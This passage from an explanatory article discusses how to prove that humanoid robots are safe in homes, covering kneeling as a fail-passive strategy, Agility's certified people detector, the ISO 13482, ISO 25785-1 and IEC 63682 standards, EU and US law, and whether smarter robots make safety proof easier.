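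Kneeling can narrow the fail-passive gap. A robot on its knees doesn't have far to fall, so cutting its power is much less dangerous. It also needs a smaller correction to stay balanced. But the robot has to kneel quickly. If kneeling took as long as the G1's slowest stops, a child who came through a doorway half a metre away would reach the robot while it was still moving.

The people detector in Agility Robotics' Digit 5 is part of the robot's safety system and runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor. NVIDIA says Agility has also joined its inspection lab for AI safety systems. Agility is therefore trying to certify some of the robot's intelligence rather than only putting a simple monitor around it. If this works, it will be good evidence that learned perception can become a safety function, at least in factories.

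Homes would be harder. Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. That suits a warehouse aisle but not a narrow kitchen. If the robot sat down whenever a toddler was near, and the toddler was near it 90% of the time, a one-hour chore would take ten hours. The child might also try to climb the robot while it was down. Agility expects to reach the home only after factories, shops and hospitals, and says that homes will require better technology and more evidence.

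### Which standards cover a humanoid at home?

Standards would spare each company from inventing its own definition of "safe enough". IEEE (2025), an international association of engineers, concluded in a report on humanoids that manufacturers need clear criteria for proving their robots are safe. The criteria for home robots are incomplete.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
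| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance actively, in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Robots for household and similar use | Draft, January 2026 |

The most relevant standard is ISO 13482. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers "personal care robots", including, where appropriate, the dangers they pose to pets. It sets no general limit on how hard a robot may hit someone, because complete and internationally recognized data on pain or injury did not exist at the time (ISO, 2014). According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision considers the conditions under which robots and people touch, and adds information on functional safety. It excludes industrial and medical robots.

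The revision reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, according to ISO, but was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, deals with the fail-passive gap more directly. It covers robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. But it excludes household use and refers makers of home robots to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose travel a person fully controls, so it wouldn't have covered the Xiangyang robot if the operator was steering it throughout. The standard is still at an early stage, as a committee draft. According to ISO (2026), after the committee agrees, at least 75% of the voting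 national bodies have to approve the next draft, and a final vote usually follows.

A third standard, IEC 63682, is specifically for household robots. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft in January, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 misses the main problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety isn't a fixed property of the robot, because the robot and the people around it change each other's behavior. An elderly man might hurry out of a robot's way and fall without the robot touching him. Lee says the standard recognizes such dangers but sets no binding criteria or tests for them, and leaves the hardest questions to guidance or later revisions.

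Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal. Older people are the main intended users of many care robots, but he says they are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. His point is strong because the industrial force limits come from tests on healthy adults, and a robot tuned to their pace could easily rush someone with a walking frame. A committee that chooses an acceptable injury rate is also making a value judgement, such as whether four injuries a day across a million homes is too many.

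Some of the criticism goes too far. IEEE Spectrum's introduction says that the revision proposes no testing methods, but a companion document to the 2014 edition contains tests, including ones for collision injuries and contact force. Manufacturers largely decide whether to follow them, using their own risk assessments to determine which tests apply, according to BSI's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482*. Lee's narrower complaint about the lack of binding tests therefore still holds. Governments are responsible for enforcement, because ISO has no power to punish anyone. Lee also says that a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms isn't really a domestic humanoid, but many families would be glad of one that worked safely in just the laundry room.

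### What the law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and creates a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, according to *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. A company can't simply declare that machinery in this category meets the rules, but must have an outside body assess it. The regulation exempts household appliances covered by certain other EU safety laws, and it isn't obvious whether a humanoid counts as an appliance. The Serbian standards body ISS lists the revised ISO 13482 under the regulation, which suggests that standards bodies expect the regulation to cover at least some service robots.

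A company could avoid the outside assessment by using a simple sensor without machine learning for the safety function. The robot would then slow down or stop more often than necessary, so the law may push manufacturers towards slower robots that are easier to check.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. A manufacturer with poor safety evidence is therefore more likely to have to pay compensation after an accident, even if nobody asked for that evidence before the sale.

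In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA can act against an employer whose robot endangers its workers, but its authority doesn't cover a family using a robot at home. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects and allows the government to order recalls, but it doesn't require companies to prove that a robot is safe before selling it. Intertek lists UL 3300, a safety standard for service robots, among North American requirements, and shops or insurers may insist on it. Agility Robotics says that members of both parties in Congress are working towards rules similar to the EU's.

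An American company can therefore sell a fast home robot without showing how often it injures people. The main restraints are the company's own caution and the risk of lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity. European law has stricter requirements for proof, but the strictest applies only to some machines.

### Would better intelligence make proof easier?

Many of today's learned controllers aren't yet safe enough for proof to be the main obstacle. A VLA that touches a person's hand in one attempt in ten would fail a safety test within the first hour. The difficulty of proving safety holds back only robots that are already safe or nearly so, such as a light, padded robot moving at moderate speed.

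Better intelligence would help those robots in some ways. The test would still take three million hours, but a robot that injured people less often would be more likely to pass. A detector that recognized when it couldn't see properly could slow the robot down, and a machine gets credit under functional safety for faults it detects itself. Better balance software could close much of the fail-passive gap, since testers can measure falls directly.

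A more capable robot can also be harder to prove safe. A robot that can cook, make beds and help somebody out of the bath meets far more situations than one that only folds laundry on a table, and each new skill adds untested ways to hurt someone. If the company keeps improving the robot, its earlier safety evidence also goes out of date.

Engineers can reduce this last problem by keeping the people detector, the safety filter and the balance software fixed for years and updating only the VLA that does the chores. Evidence about how safe the fixed parts are would then accumulate across the whole fleet, although a new VLA might move the robot into situations where those parts haven't been tested.

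Researchers have also studied how to prove that robots are safe less than they have studied the robots themselves. Of the 121 studies in Sárosi's review of humanoid safety, most deal with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer deal with standards, which the review found lag behind the technology. Shared crash-test data for children, agreed tests for balance and a public count of injuries per hour would make it easier to judge whether a home robot is safe, and none of them requires a more intelligent robot.
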